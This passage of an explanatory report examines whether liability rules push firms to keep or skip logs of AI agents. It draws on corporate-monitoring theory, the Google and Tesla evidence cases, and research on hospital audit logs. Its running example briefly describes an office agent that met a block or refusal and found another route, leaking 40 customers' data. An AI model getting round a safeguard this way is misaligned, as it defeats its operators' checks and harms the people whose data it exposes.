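| Firm kept all eight lines | Customers can obtain them in discovery | Access depends on national procedure |
| Firm never recorded them | No penalty under Rule 37(e); customers rely on the email and witnesses | Customers usually lose on points they cannot prove, unless a national rule eases the burden |
| Firm deleted them on schedule before expecting a lawsuit | Usually no penalty | Much the same as if the firm had never recorded them |
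| Firm deleted them after Halden's buyer called | Measures to cure the harm; a presumption against the firm only if it meant to deprive the customers of the evidence | National rules differ; some courts can draw conclusions against the firm |

The buyer's call matters in an American court because it arguably gave the firm reason to expect a lawsuit. If Reyes deletes the transcript that afternoon, the customers' lawyer can argue that she did it on purpose. The lawyer could not make that argument if the firm had never recorded written reasoning or approvals, because there would have been no deletion.

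In California, the firm also could not defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, bars that defense for any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI system. Air Canada made a similar argument before a Canadian tribunal, suggesting that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. In 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument and awarded damages to the passenger, who had kept a screenshot of the chat.

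AB 316 does not shift the burden of proof. The firm can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame somebody else, such as the model's developer. Without a log, the customers would struggle to rebut these arguments, and a claim against the developer would have almost no chance of succeeding. The customers could not show that the agent had met a refusal, let alone that a defect had led it to look for another route.

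In the EU, any customers who are sole traders might do better, because their prices could count as personal data. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that the firm in charge of the data, not the victim, has to prove that its security measures were appropriate. Reyes's firm would struggle to prove this without a record of its agent's checks and approvals, so here the missing records would hurt the firm rather than the customers.

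The Product Liability Directive would have a similar effect for consumers. If a household buys a new agent in 2027 to tidy its computer and the agent deletes the family's photographs, a developer that has a log must disclose the relevant part or face a presumption that the agent was defective. If the developer has no log, the family can argue that a defect is likely and that the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. If the court agrees, the developer would have to show, without a log, that its agent worked properly. An American court would not offer the family a presumption on the same terms, and American courts still disagree about whether software is a product.

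## Whether fear of lawsuits leads firms to record or read less

An American court can penalize Reyes's firm for deleting the office log after Halden's buyer called, but usually not for never having kept one. Critics of complete records therefore expect firms to record less. The theory behind this prediction dates from the 1990s and originally concerned wrongdoing by employees. The evidence that firms behave this way is much weaker than the theory.

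### Why monitoring can raise a firm's legal bill

American companies are liable for most wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employee broke company rules. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that this liability can lead firms to monitor their staff less, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, developed the argument. Monitoring prevents some wrongdoing, which lowers the penalties a firm can expect (the "deterrent effect"). It also makes the authorities more likely to find out about the remaining wrongdoing, which raises those penalties (the "liability enhancement effect"). If the second effect is larger, a firm that monitors can expect to pay more in penalties than one that doesn't.

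A securities firm might consider taping its brokers' phone calls to catch fraud. The tapes would deter some brokers from cheating, but prosecutors could use them against the firm over any fraud that still occurred. Arlen and Kraakman cite the investment firm Princeton Newport, where the government got evidence of alleged wrongdoing from the firm's own documents and recordings of traders' calls.

Their numerical example shows how monitoring can raise a firm's expected costs even when it reduces wrongdoing. Without monitoring, five employees commit a wrong and the authorities detect one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees commit it, but the authorities detect half, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. A bigger fine makes monitoring even less attractive. Coffee (2022) describes a group of critics who still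 oppose harsh penalties for companies partly because they expect the penalties to reduce monitoring.

### The same sum for an agent's log

Let h be the chance that an agent does harm in a given year, p the chance that the firm is liable if it does, D the damages, and c the yearly cost of keeping and reviewing records. The subscript 0 means without records and 1 means with them. A firm that cares only about money keeps records if

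h₀·p₀·D > h₁·p₁·D + c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Reyes's firm has a 10% chance of a harmful leak each year. Without a log, victims win 30% of the time, because they can't show what went wrong. With a log that staff review, the firm catches some problems early, which cuts the risk to 6%, but victims of the remaining leaks win 80% of the time. Damages are $1 million, and the records cost $5,000 a year.

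- Without records, the firm expects to pay 10% × 30% × $1m = $30,000.
- With records, it expects to pay 6% × 80% × $1m + $5,000 = $53,000.

The log cuts harm by 40% but leaves the firm $23,000 a year worse off. It would save the firm money only if it cut the risk of harm to below about 3.1%. Higher damages make the firm's loss larger: at $10 million, the firm expects to pay $300,000 without the log and $485,000 with it.

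Fear of lawsuits discourages only measures that leave evidence. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish monitoring from preventive measures, such as tighter security at a drug warehouse, which make wrongdoing harder without making it easier to prove. A checkpoint that blocks a suspicious email is preventive in this sense, so a firm worried about lawsuits could still use one but would prefer not to log the block.

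The formula also leaves out a log's value outside lawsuits. Engineers need traces to repair faulty agents. If the office log saved the firm more than $23,000 a year in repairs, the firm would keep it despite the legal risk. Where victims must prove fault, as the 40 customers probably would, a carefully reviewed log might lower p₁ by showing that the firm took care. Arlen and Kraakman's perverse effect is strongest under strict liability, where care is no defence.

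### Two ways to change the answer

Lawmakers could make it more expensive to have no records. If courts presumed against a firm without them, p₀ might rise to 90%, and the firm would expect to pay $90,000 without records. It would then keep records, because it would expect to pay $53,000 with them.

Lawmakers could instead make it cheaper for firms to have records by barring victims from using the records a firm keeps to review its own agents. If this rule brought p₁ back down to 30%, the firm would expect to pay $23,000 with records and $30,000 without them.

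The table shows the results for 1,000 firms like this one, assuming one victim per leak.

| Rule | Cost without records | Cost with records | Firm's choice | Victims a year | Victims paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $30,000 | $53,000 | No records | 100 | 30 |
| Presumption against missing records | $90,000 | $53,000 | Records | 60 | 48 |
| Shield for self-review | $30,000 | $23,000 | Records | 60 | 18 |

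Both rules prevent 40 leaks, but under the shield only 18 of the people hurt by the remaining leaks get paid, fewer than when no firm kept records at all. A supporter of the shield could fairly reply that it leaves 42 victims unpaid, compared with 70 under no special rule, though the presumption leaves 12.

On these numbers, the presumption is clearly better for victims, and it needn't be very strong, because raising p₀ above 53% is enough. But it has to cover records that a firm never made. The EU's new product liability rules partly do this, while the American sanctions for lost evidence do not. A presumption is also hard on a small firm whose agent did nothing wrong if the firm cannot prove it.

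Arlen and Kraakman prefer to combine high penalties with a reduction for firms that monitor and report properly. A firm that did both properly would still pay the harm divided by the chance of detection. If that chance is 80% in the office example, the firm would pay $1.25 million per leak and its yearly cost would be $65,000. Recording would then be cheaper only if the penalty for a firm without records exceeded about $2.2 million. Arlen and Kraakman leave aside private lawsuits, where damages that large might encourage frivolous claims.

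### Keeping a log and reading it

A firm can also keep a log and never read it. Brokers may behave better merely because they know they are being recorded, although Arlen and Kraakman note that brokers may doubt anyone will listen. A log does not improve an AI agent's behavior unless somebody reads it and changes something, so an unread log gives victims evidence but does not prevent harm.

If $1,000 of the $5,000 pays for storage and the rest for review, an unread log costs the firm 10% × 80% × $1m + $1,000, or $81,000, compared with $53,000 if staff review it. So a firm that has to keep a log, or keeps one for its engineers, has a good financial reason to read it.

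But the critics' worry about what a firm learns from its own logs still applies. If the firm hasn't fixed a known problem by the next leak, an American jury can award punitive damages on top of compensation. If punitive damages raised the average award against a firm that reads its log to $2 million, reading would cost the firm $101,000 and it would do better not to read it. The break-even average award is about $1.6 million. Knowing about a violation can also create a duty to report it. Arlen and Kraakman mention statutes that make managers personally liable for failing to tell the authorities about certain violations.

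Courts can also enforce a duty to record more easily than a duty to read the records. Arlen and Kraakman expect judges to find it much easier to assess tape recorders and video cameras than to assess human effort to detect fraud. A requirement to keep agent logs might therefore produce many logs but little review, unless lawmakers also reduce the legal risk of reading them, as the FAA does for routine flight data.

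### Google's disappearing chats

A well-documented case of a large firm failing to preserve evidence concerns messages between employees, not software logs. Google typically deleted its staff's internal chats after 24 hours. In April 2021, plaintiffs suing over its Play Store asked why the documents it had produced contained so few chats. That October, Google said it had not suspended the deletion when the litigation began, according to eDiscovery Today's *Google Sanctioned for Google Chat Spoliation* (2023). Judge James Donato concluded that Google had given each employee "carte blanche" to decide what to preserve, as quoted in Fox Business' *Judge accuses Google of falling 'strikingly short' in retaining employee chat messages*. Google replied that its teams had worked conscientiously for years.

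In March 2023 Donato ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' costs of bringing the matter to court, and left open further sanctions. He imposed these later that year at the trial of the case brought by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, when he told jurors they could infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google, according to a Verge report quoted in The Blaze's *Never seen anything so egregious*. The jury ruled for Epic (Edelman, *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*), though nobody can say how much the missing chats contributed.

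In a separate lawsuit, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that Google had deleted chats daily for nearly four years while under investigation, and stopped only just before the department moved for sanctions. This is the department's account, but if the timing is right, it supports both halves of the theory, because Google deleted potential evidence while doing so had little consequence and changed its practice when a penalty was close.

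This is still one company, and employees differ from agents because they can choose what to write in a chat they know will be kept. A firm that wants an agent's log to contain less has to change its settings, which leaves evidence of the decision.

### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) is closer to a case about an AI agent, because the missing record came from a machine. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on. As he bent down to look for his phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

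Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "snapshot" of what its cameras and computer had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. When the plaintiffs asked for the data in 2023, Tesla told them that it couldn't find any snapshot and that the car had apparently never sent one. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computer back from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that a hacker working for the plaintiffs took only minutes to find the snapshot on a copy of the computer's contents, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database.

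The plaintiffs asked the court to punish Tesla by deciding the case in their favour, or at least by treating the car as defective. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused both requests in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She found Tesla negligent, but did not find enough evidence that it had meant to withhold or destroy the data. The plaintiffs also had the snapshot by then, with three months left before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay their costs of recovering and analysing the snapshot.

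That sum is trivial for a company of Tesla's size, and there might have been no penalty at all if the hacker had failed. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). An unnamed person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Tesla called it an "irrelevant issue". If the source is right, losing a record can cost a firm far more than the formal sanctions, because jurors may punish the firm for the loss even when the judge does not.

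Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the company would never have hidden the snapshot, because it showed that an attentive driver had time to react. The plaintiffs used the same data to argue that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away and failed to warn him. A firm deciding whether to keep a log often can't know which side it will help, so its guess at p₁ may be badly wrong.

Bloom declined to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed (Insurance Journal, 2026). In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or cut the punitive damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Business groups also want the verdict reversed. Their arguments in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) concern the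 car's design, its warnings and the size of the award, so the appeal, which was still pending in August, may settle little about missing data.

There is no sign that Tesla has responded by recording less, and it has strong engineering reasons not to. But the hacker says Tesla has tightened access to crash data, and that he could not recover the snapshot from a similar crash today. He is only one source. If he is right, Tesla responded by keeping the record and making it harder for anyone else to read, a possibility the formula does not account for.

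In another Florida case, a judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded orders to hand over evidence. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Tesla produced 123,000 pages of test reports and other material four days before the hearing, nearly two years after the second order. The flyingpenguin blog post *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire* describes another dispute in the case, over Tesla's internal list of incidents. Tesla claims that the list is confidential because its lawyers ordered it, while the plaintiffs reply that federal law requires carmakers to report such incidents anyway. A firm can thus try to keep its self-reviews confidential without any new law, by having lawyers run them.

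### What a legal shield did for American hospitals

In the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, Congress protected the reports and analyses of mistakes that hospitals send to outside "patient safety organizations", which study them and suggest improvements. With a few exceptions, nobody can obtain this material for a lawsuit. The protection does not cover the patient's medical record, billing information or other original documents, so an injured patient can still use these as evidence.

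In the formula's terms, the Act protects reading but not recording. That makes sense for hospitals, which would keep charts anyway to treat patients and send bills. A similar law for agents would let a firm review its logs without creating new evidence against itself. But victims could still obtain the logs, so p₁ would stay at 80% and Reyes's firm would have no new reason to start keeping them.

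Twenty years later, HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general, concludes that the programme has fallen short nationally. The inspector general had found in 2019 that more than half of acute care hospitals took part and that nearly all of those valued it. But from 2010 to 2022, only 3 to 13 organizations a year passed data on to the national database meant to let hospitals learn from one another. Some hospitals were reluctant to share data because they were unsure how far the legal protection went.

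The programme also doesn't seem to have made hospitals notice much more harm. About 27% of hospitalized patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, suffered some harm in 2008, and 25% did in 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals' own reporting systems had missed 49% of such events, although most of the hospitals in the sample worked with a patient safety organization.

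The shield may still have increased reporting. There were no comparable hospitals without access to it, so nobody can tell how much hospitals would have reported without the shield, and the inspector general notes that there is little research on the programme's overall effect. The account of hospitals' legal worries comes from interviews with five patient safety organizations, four hospitals and a few experts. Hospitals also complained of having to report the same event in different ways to several bodies, a problem that no legal privilege would fix. The safest conclusion is that a shield doesn't by itself make organizations find their mistakes when it is unclear what it protects.

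### What lawyers say about keeping AI logs

The evidence on AI agents themselves is mostly anecdotal. In *AI compliance*, a podcast from the law firm Reed Smith, Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) discuss whether financial firms and other regulated businesses must keep what AI tools produce. Craparo says "it depends". Output that proves a firm followed a compliance procedure may be a record it has to keep, while a draft that someone edits and saves elsewhere may not be. She says regulators tend to be deliberately vague about new technology.

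Diana says some clients now keep material from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, for longer in case they need it, because they don't know how regulators will react. He thinks it is hard to argue against keeping a record of chatbots that talk to customers. He suspects that most firms "take the risk" of not capturing everything from internal uses, including agents.

This is one firm's impression of its clients. The fourth speaker, Robert Cruz, works for Smarsh, which sells archiving software and so gains when firms keep more records. Good survey evidence on how and why firms set retention periods for agent logs seems to be lacking.

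Diana's reasons also differ from those in the theory. He says that legal and compliance staff don't want to obstruct AI, that the business moves too fast for them to keep up, and that they find it hard to refuse without firm guidance. He does not describe clients discarding logs to keep them from future plaintiffs, though a firm with that motive would have little reason to disclose it. If haste is the main cause, a clear rule about what to keep might help more than a presumption or a shield.

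## What electronic health records did to malpractice claims and patient charts

Medicine has already come close to recording everything. Twenty-five years ago, most American doctors kept paper charts. By 2018, 78.7% of office-based doctors had a certified electronic system, according to *QuickStats* (2020), a federal health bulletin. Lawyers and researchers have therefore had time to see how detailed records affect lawsuits and whether the people who use them can still find the important information.

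### The chart and the audit log

An electronic health record has two parts. Clinicians write the chart, which holds their notes, orders and test results. The software generates the audit log, which lists who opened the chart, when, and often whether they viewed, printed or changed something. The chart is like an agent's written account of its own work, and the audit log is like a gateway's log of the agent's requests.

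Federal law in the United States requires providers with electronic records to keep an audit log. A legal handbook quoted in the New York ruling *Gilbert v Highland Hosp* (Supreme Court, Monroe County, 2016) was optimistic in saying that "No one can escape the audit trail." The law firm Corboy & Demetrio (2014) reported that in a federal survey from the early 2010s, nearly half of hospitals said their systems let people improperly delete, disable or alter the log. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Emerging EHR Risks* (2014) adds that only 61% of hospitals tracked each time a user switched the log off, and 44% tracked whether someone had typed, dictated or pasted an entry.

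Certified systems must now be able to record every action and show whether anyone has altered the log, according to OTLA Trial Lawyer (2023). But hospitals still choose many of the settings. Artigliere, Brouillard and colleagues (2017) warn in *Diagnosing and Treating Legal Ailments of the Electronic Health Record* that users can change at will some of the settings that affect a record's integrity.

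### Hospitals that put off going digital

The best evidence that fear of lawsuits can reduce recording comes from when hospitals were deciding whether to replace paper records. In *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of IT*, Miller and Tucker (2011) found that hospitals were about a third less likely to adopt electronic records after their state passed rules making those records easier to use in court. This fits Arlen and Kraakman's theory better than the Google and Tesla cases do, because the hospitals avoided creating the evidence in the first place.

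The hospitals may have worried too much. Miller and Tucker cite a survey of 41 malpractice cases that found none in which an automated record had hindered the defence. They also cite a critic who thought such anecdotes did not account for the risk from the extra data that electronic systems store.

The reluctance didn't last. In 2009 Congress authorized an estimated $14 billion to $27 billion to promote electronic records, and it later penalized providers that didn't adopt them. This didn't require limiting what courts could see. If regulators want firms to log their agents' actions, paying for logs or fining firms that don't keep them might work as well as a legal shield, and victims could still use the logs as evidence.

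### Malpractice claims with and without electronic records

Three studies compared malpractice claims against office doctors with and without electronic records. Virapongse, Bates and colleagues (2008), in *Electronic health records and malpractice claims in office practice*, surveyed Massachusetts doctors in 2005 and looked up which had a history of paid claims. Quinn, Kats and colleagues (2012), in *The relationship between electronic health records and malpractice claims*, used a Massachusetts insurer's files from 1995 to 2007 to compare doctors' insured years before and after they adopted electronic records. Victoroff, Drury and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Electronic Health Records on Malpractice Claims*, made both kinds of comparison for 894 doctors in Colorado.

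In the table, a ratio below 1 means fewer claims with electronic records. If the 95% interval includes 1, the data are also consistent with no difference.

| Study | Comparison | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virapongse and colleagues | Users and non-users | 0.69 | 0.40 to 1.20 |
| Quinn and colleagues | Before and after adoption | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.71 |
| Victoroff and colleagues | Users and non-users | 0.88 | 0.52 to 1.46 |
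| Victoroff and colleagues | Before and after adoption | 0.73 | 0.41 to 1.29 |

Only Quinn and colleagues found a clear difference, an apparent fall of 84%, and there are good reasons to doubt its size. That figure rests on 49 claims before adoption and two afterwards (I.M. Matters, *EHRs associated with fewer malpractice claims, study indicates*, 2012). Doctors who adopted electronic records early may have practised in ways that led to fewer claims anyway. Medical Xpress (2012) notes that Massachusetts made major changes to its health system in 2006, near the end of the study period.

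The delay between an injury and a claim is probably a bigger problem. Steven Simon, one of the researchers, told American Medical News (2012) that it can last several years. If a doctor adopted electronic records in 2005, many claims over later injuries may not have reached the insurer's files in time to be counted. Two more such claims would have doubled the ratio to about 0.32.

The Colorado study gives another reason to doubt that electronic records themselves cut claims by 84%. Its researchers read summaries of 1,569 claims and judged that an electronic record's features could plausibly have prevented 3% of them.

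The 2008 study found a similar gap. About 6.1% of doctors with electronic records had a paid claim in their history, compared with 10.8% of those without. Much of this difference also disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, specialty and practice size.

So electronic records probably didn't change the number of claims very much, and none of the three studies found an increase. This is mildly reassuring for a firm that fears its logs will lead to more claims. But the firm also worries about how often claimants with good evidence win, and the studies only count claims.

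Neurosurgeons at an institute in Phoenix went further and offered patients video recordings of their clinic visits, which are closer to a full transcript. Of 98,474 patients seen from 2015 to 2017, 15,254 used the recordings, and none of those patients filed a claim, according to *Medico-Legal Implications of Video Recordings of Clinic Visits in Malpractice Claims*. Surgeons who recorded more visits did not have a significantly different claim rate from the rest. But patients who sign up for a video may already trust their surgeon more, and three years may be too short for some lawsuits to appear.

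### More data, quicker settlements

Critics of complete records expect extra data to slow everybody down. Ransbotham, Overby and Jernigan (2020), in *Electronic Trace Data and Legal Outcomes*, tested this on malpractice claims against hospitals. They start from a simple equation:

resolution time = (volume of data ÷ speed of analysis) + other factors

An electronic record gives lawyers more material to review, because it contains messages, test results and the audit log. Lawyers can also review it faster, because they can search it and don't have to decipher handwriting. Whether cases take longer depends on which effect is larger.

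Ransbotham and colleagues examined 7,411 claims filed against 161 Florida hospitals between 1999 and 2007. They followed the claims through 2019, so nearly all had time to be resolved. The average claim took 1,189 days from injury to resolution. After accounting for differences between hospitals, years and types of claim, they found that basic electronic records shortened that time by 141 days, or about 12%. Advanced systems, in which doctors also entered their orders and notes electronically, shortened it by 251 days.

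Hospitals were not randomly assigned to adopt electronic records, so those that did might have settled claims faster anyway. That explanation is less likely because the improvement appeared only in the year after adoption. The size of the effect is less certain, since the time saved by advanced systems fell to 128 days when the analysis measured the backlog of open claims at each hospital instead of in its county.

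The largest reductions were for claims settled before anyone filed a lawsuit, where basic records cut the time to settlement by about 25% and advanced ones by about 41%. For claims settled after filing but before trial, the reductions were 5% and 12%, and there was no detectable effect on the 138 claims that reached trial. Claimants also seem to have abandoned claims sooner when the hospital had an advanced system. The most likely explanation is that both sides could quickly see from the record whether a claim was worth pursuing.

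This is the best evidence against the idea that fuller records overwhelm their readers, at least when those readers are lawyers examining one patient's care. However, quicker settlements aren't necessarily fairer. Records from 1999 to 2007 were also much thinner than today's, although adding claims filed up to 2011 gave similar results.

### The risks that Mangalmurti foresaw

In 2010, soon after the federal funding began, Mangalmurti, Murtagh and Mello warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that electronic records could also increase doctors' liability. According to Hayes's summary of their article, they expected the risks to change over time. During the move from paper, clinicians would make mistakes with unfamiliar software and leave gaps in the chart. Later, electronic evidence would change how both sides argued malpractice cases. Eventually, courts might expect more of doctors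 because doctors would have more information available.

Incident reports from a hospital system that replaced its software give the first prediction some support. *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents* counted 82 reports of incidents related to electronic records in the six months before the change and 501 in the six months after. Staff being more alert to the new system's faults may explain some of this sixfold rise, but probably not all of it.

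In OncLive's *Electronic Health Records Can Increase Malpractice Liability*, Mangalmurti also described a tradeoff in how many warnings a system gives. Warning of every possible error wastes hours and leads people to ignore the warnings, while giving hardly any lets through mistakes the system could have stopped.

He was blunter about the audit log. In *Electronic fingerprints are making some malpractice claims indefensible*, he says that lawyers would know everything a doctor did on the computer and for how long, and that even a doctor who did everything right could look bad. The lawsuits of the past decade show how much a log can prove and how hard it can be to obtain.

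### Getting the log from a hospital

Cynthia Gilbert went to a hospital in Rochester, New York, in November 2013 with severe abdominal pain. According to the lawsuit, the hospital diagnosed constipation and sent her home after five or six hours without a doctor seeing her. She died the next day of a twisted bowel. The chart didn't show whether the senior emergency doctor had reviewed her case, so her estate asked for the audit log.

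The hospital objected that the log would show only what the doctor did with the electronic record. The judge agreed but ordered the hospital to produce the log anyway, because whether the doctor opened the chart was relevant even if the doctor could also have discussed the patient in a corridor. The judge also rejected the argument that the estate first had to cast doubt on the chart's authenticity.

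Other New York patients have had to justify their requests. In *Vargas v Lee*, an appeals court allowed a patient to get the log for the period just after his foot surgery, partly so that his lawyers could check that the chart was complete and unaltered (New York Appellate Digest, 2019). But *Vargas* did not change the law, according to a 2025 ruling published by the New York State Unified Court System. Under that ruling, patients must still make a good-faith showing that something is wrong with the records, such as missing pages, if they want the log before trying other ways of getting evidence.

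Even a hospital that hands over an audit log may leave out part of it. In *Burnette v. Nockels* (2025), a woman alleged that surgeons had operated on the wrong part of her spine. The hospital gave her an audit log in five spreadsheets. Her technical expert said that standard fields were missing and that the log ended before the date the hospital produced the chart, so it could not show later changes. The Appellate Court of Illinois upheld an order letting the expert supervise while hospital staff extracted the unfiltered data. The court considered three hours of one employee's time a reasonable burden.

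This precedent is useful to anyone who suspects that a firm has filtered an agent's log. A lawyer who receives a spreadsheet sees only the dates and columns that somebody chose to export. If the lawyer can watch the data being extracted, that person has much less choice about what to leave out.

### Four years of argument about a log

Anthony Meherg was born by emergency caesarean at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago in 2014. His mother sued in 2018, alleging that staff had failed to respond to signs of distress and that he had suffered brain damage. She asked for a log of every change to the medical records.

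In *Meherg v. Rush University Medical Center* (2025), the Appellate Court of Illinois recounts that Rush produced logs it called "audit trails". They listed the time, user, workstation and part of the record for each access, but not what the user had changed. During a filmed inspection of the live system, Rush staff found another tool that marked which accesses involved a modification, but it didn't show the modification either. Rush insisted that its software could not produce a word-for-word list of changes.

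In January 2022 the trial judge lost patience and found Rush liable. The ruling alarmed hospitals because no one had yet testified about the medical care. *Sanctions against health system demonstrate that it's time to get serious*, a journal article published that August, called the ruling the leading example of why patients' lawyers want audit logs.

The Illinois Supreme Court had the decision vacated in 2023. Two years later, the appeals court found that Rush had produced the history of changes, because the chart it handed over in 2019 included every version of each edited note. Rush had failed to disclose records from a separate system, but no order had required it to. The case went back to the trial court eleven years after the birth.

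Much of this dispute was over terminology. The log recorded who had changed a note, and the chart contained the old and new text, so a reader needed both to know who had changed what. The office agent's default trace has a similar gap, because it records that an email tool ran but not what the email contained. If Reyes's firm kept the text in another system, lawyers for the 40 customers might spend months requesting it from the wrong one.

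### What the logs have proved

Audit logs are strongest as evidence when they contradict a person's account of when something happened. In one case, a twin died in the womb about half an hour before delivery. The nurse said she had watched the mother's monitor vigilantly throughout an eight-hour shift, but the mother remembered seeing her only once or twice. According to JD Supra's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Production*, the log showed that the nurse had entered most of her notes at the end of the shift. A paper chart listing a time for each note would have hidden this. She may still have been watching, but late notes are much weaker evidence of that than notes made at the time.

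Edits after a bad outcome are more damaging. *Late Electronic Medical Record Entries Create Indefensible ED Malpractice Claims* (2018) describes a physician assistant who altered a patient's chart three days after the bad outcome. The patient's expert could tell exactly what he had changed, and the case quickly became impossible to defend.

A similar edit can have more than one explanation. At UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, a patient's family alleged that a quality official had opened his record three days after he died and marked him as difficult to intubate, a warning that staff should have seen while he was alive. Healthcare IT Today's *EMR Software and EHR Audit Trails* (2011) reports that the family's lawyers relied on the audit log. The hospital said the change was part of its quality review, and the judge refused to let the family seek punitive damages over it. The log could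 establish who opened the record and when, but the judge still had to interpret the edit.

Timestamps can also mislead. The time beside a laboratory result may be when a nurse took the sample or when the laboratory returned the result, according to *EP Defendants Need Forensic IT Experts to Explain EMRs*. A claim of delay can depend on which it was, and a lawyer who doesn't know the software can misread the entry even when it is accurate and nobody has tampered with it.

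In *Shaheen & Anor v Daish* (2025), the English High Court had to decide whether a GP had told a patient, Mr Ahmed, that he needed a chest X-ray. Mr Ahmed later died, and his family sued over the delay in treating his cancer. The judge used the electronic record's log to reconstruct the consultation minute by minute, according to Lanchester (2026). The judge found that the GP had not told him, as Gatehouse Chambers' *Shaheen & Anor v Daish [2025] EWHC 3056 (KB)* explains. The Expert Witness Institute concludes that completing a task on a computer doesn't prove that anyone told the patient about it. Reyes's approval in line 7 of the office log has the same limit.

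### Longer charts and more copied text

While lawyers were learning to use the log, the chart was becoming harder for clinicians to read. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade at an Academic Medical Center*, analysed about 2.7 million notes. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. In 2018, more than half the text of a typical note was identical to text in the patient's previous note. Clinicians typed less than a third of the words that year, and the rest came from templates or copying.

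*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) found much the same on a larger scale. In more than 100 million notes from one Pennsylvania health system, half the text duplicated something already written about the same patient. The share rose from 33% for notes written in 2015 to 54% in 2020.

Extra length in a chart does harm when a doctor has only ten minutes to read it, because the doctor gets through less of what is new. Copying can also make a chart false. If a doctor pastes in yesterday's examination, the chart shows an examination today that may not have happened. A log of how text was entered could reveal the copying, but most hospitals in the federal survey did not track this.

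Few lawsuits seem to involve copied text. In an analysis reported by CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals, about 1% of malpractice cases closed between 2017 and 2021 involved problems with electronic records, and about a third of those involved copied or pre-filled text. These figures may understate the harm, because a patient may never find out that their doctor overlooked a line in a bloated chart, and the people who classify claims may not either.

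### Results that nobody acted on

Test results are a better measure of whether people notice what a system records, since each one is supposed to reach a particular doctor. Singh, Spitzmueller and colleagues (2013), in *Information Overload and Missed Test Results in Electronic Health Record–Based Settings*, surveyed about 2,600 primary care practitioners in the US health system for veterans. The practitioners reported a median of 63 alerts a day. About 70% said they received more than they could manage effectively, and 30% said they had missed results, which delayed a patient's care. Only about half of those invited answered, and they may have been more frustrated than the rest. The figures are also the practitioners' own estimates, though doctors have little reason to exaggerate their own mistakes.

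A decision by New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner shows how staff can lose sight of a result that is still on file. A woman's chest X-ray showed a mass on her lung, and the report recommended further imaging. In the hospital's system, a result dropped to the bottom of the queue 24 hours after somebody opened it, even if nobody had acknowledged it. Nobody arranged the imaging. About 20 months later she came back with headaches and weakness on one side, and staff reviewing her history found the report. She died shortly afterwards.

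The record was complete the whole time, and someone reading a log of views might even have concluded that staff had dealt with the X-ray. She needed a list that kept each result visible until somebody acted on it, and a longer record would not have helped her.

### From patient charts to agents' logs

In medicine, the overload comes from the notes and alerts that clinicians have to read during care. The audit log may be far longer, but clinicians never look at it, so it doesn't slow them down, and lawyers open it only for a particular patient and period. A firm could likewise store every tool call its agents make and show Reyes only the recipient, the customers named in the attachment and the earlier block. The argument for short records therefore only supports showing reviewers less.

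The nurse's late notes are also a good reason to prefer a gateway's log to an agent's own summary of what it did. An agent's log may be better evidence than a hospital's of what information was received. A doctor can open a test result without reading it, but when software returns 41 customer records to a model, the log shows exactly what text the model received. It doesn't show which parts of that text affected the model's next step.

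The growth of patient charts is a poorer guide to how agents' transcripts will grow, because clinicians write partly for lawyers and insurers. Ransbotham and colleagues report that doctors who have been sued advise others to "document, document, document". Until 2021, what American doctors could charge for an office visit also depended partly on how much of the patient's history and examination they documented, which encouraged long templates throughout the decade that Rule and colleagues studied. Agents don't have this billing incentive, and their transcripts repeat text because the application sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step. Software can remove those repeats without losing information, but a paragraph pasted into a chart might mean that the doctor checked again and found no change.

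Patients also have a legal advantage that the 40 customers lack. When the hospital in Rochester called the request for its audit log a "fishing expedition", the judge replied that the family knew the log must exist, because federal and state law required the hospital to keep one. The customers could ask Reyes's firm for its agent's log, but with no law requiring the firm to keep one, they couldn't be sure it existed.

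## Whether anyone can read the records of AI agents

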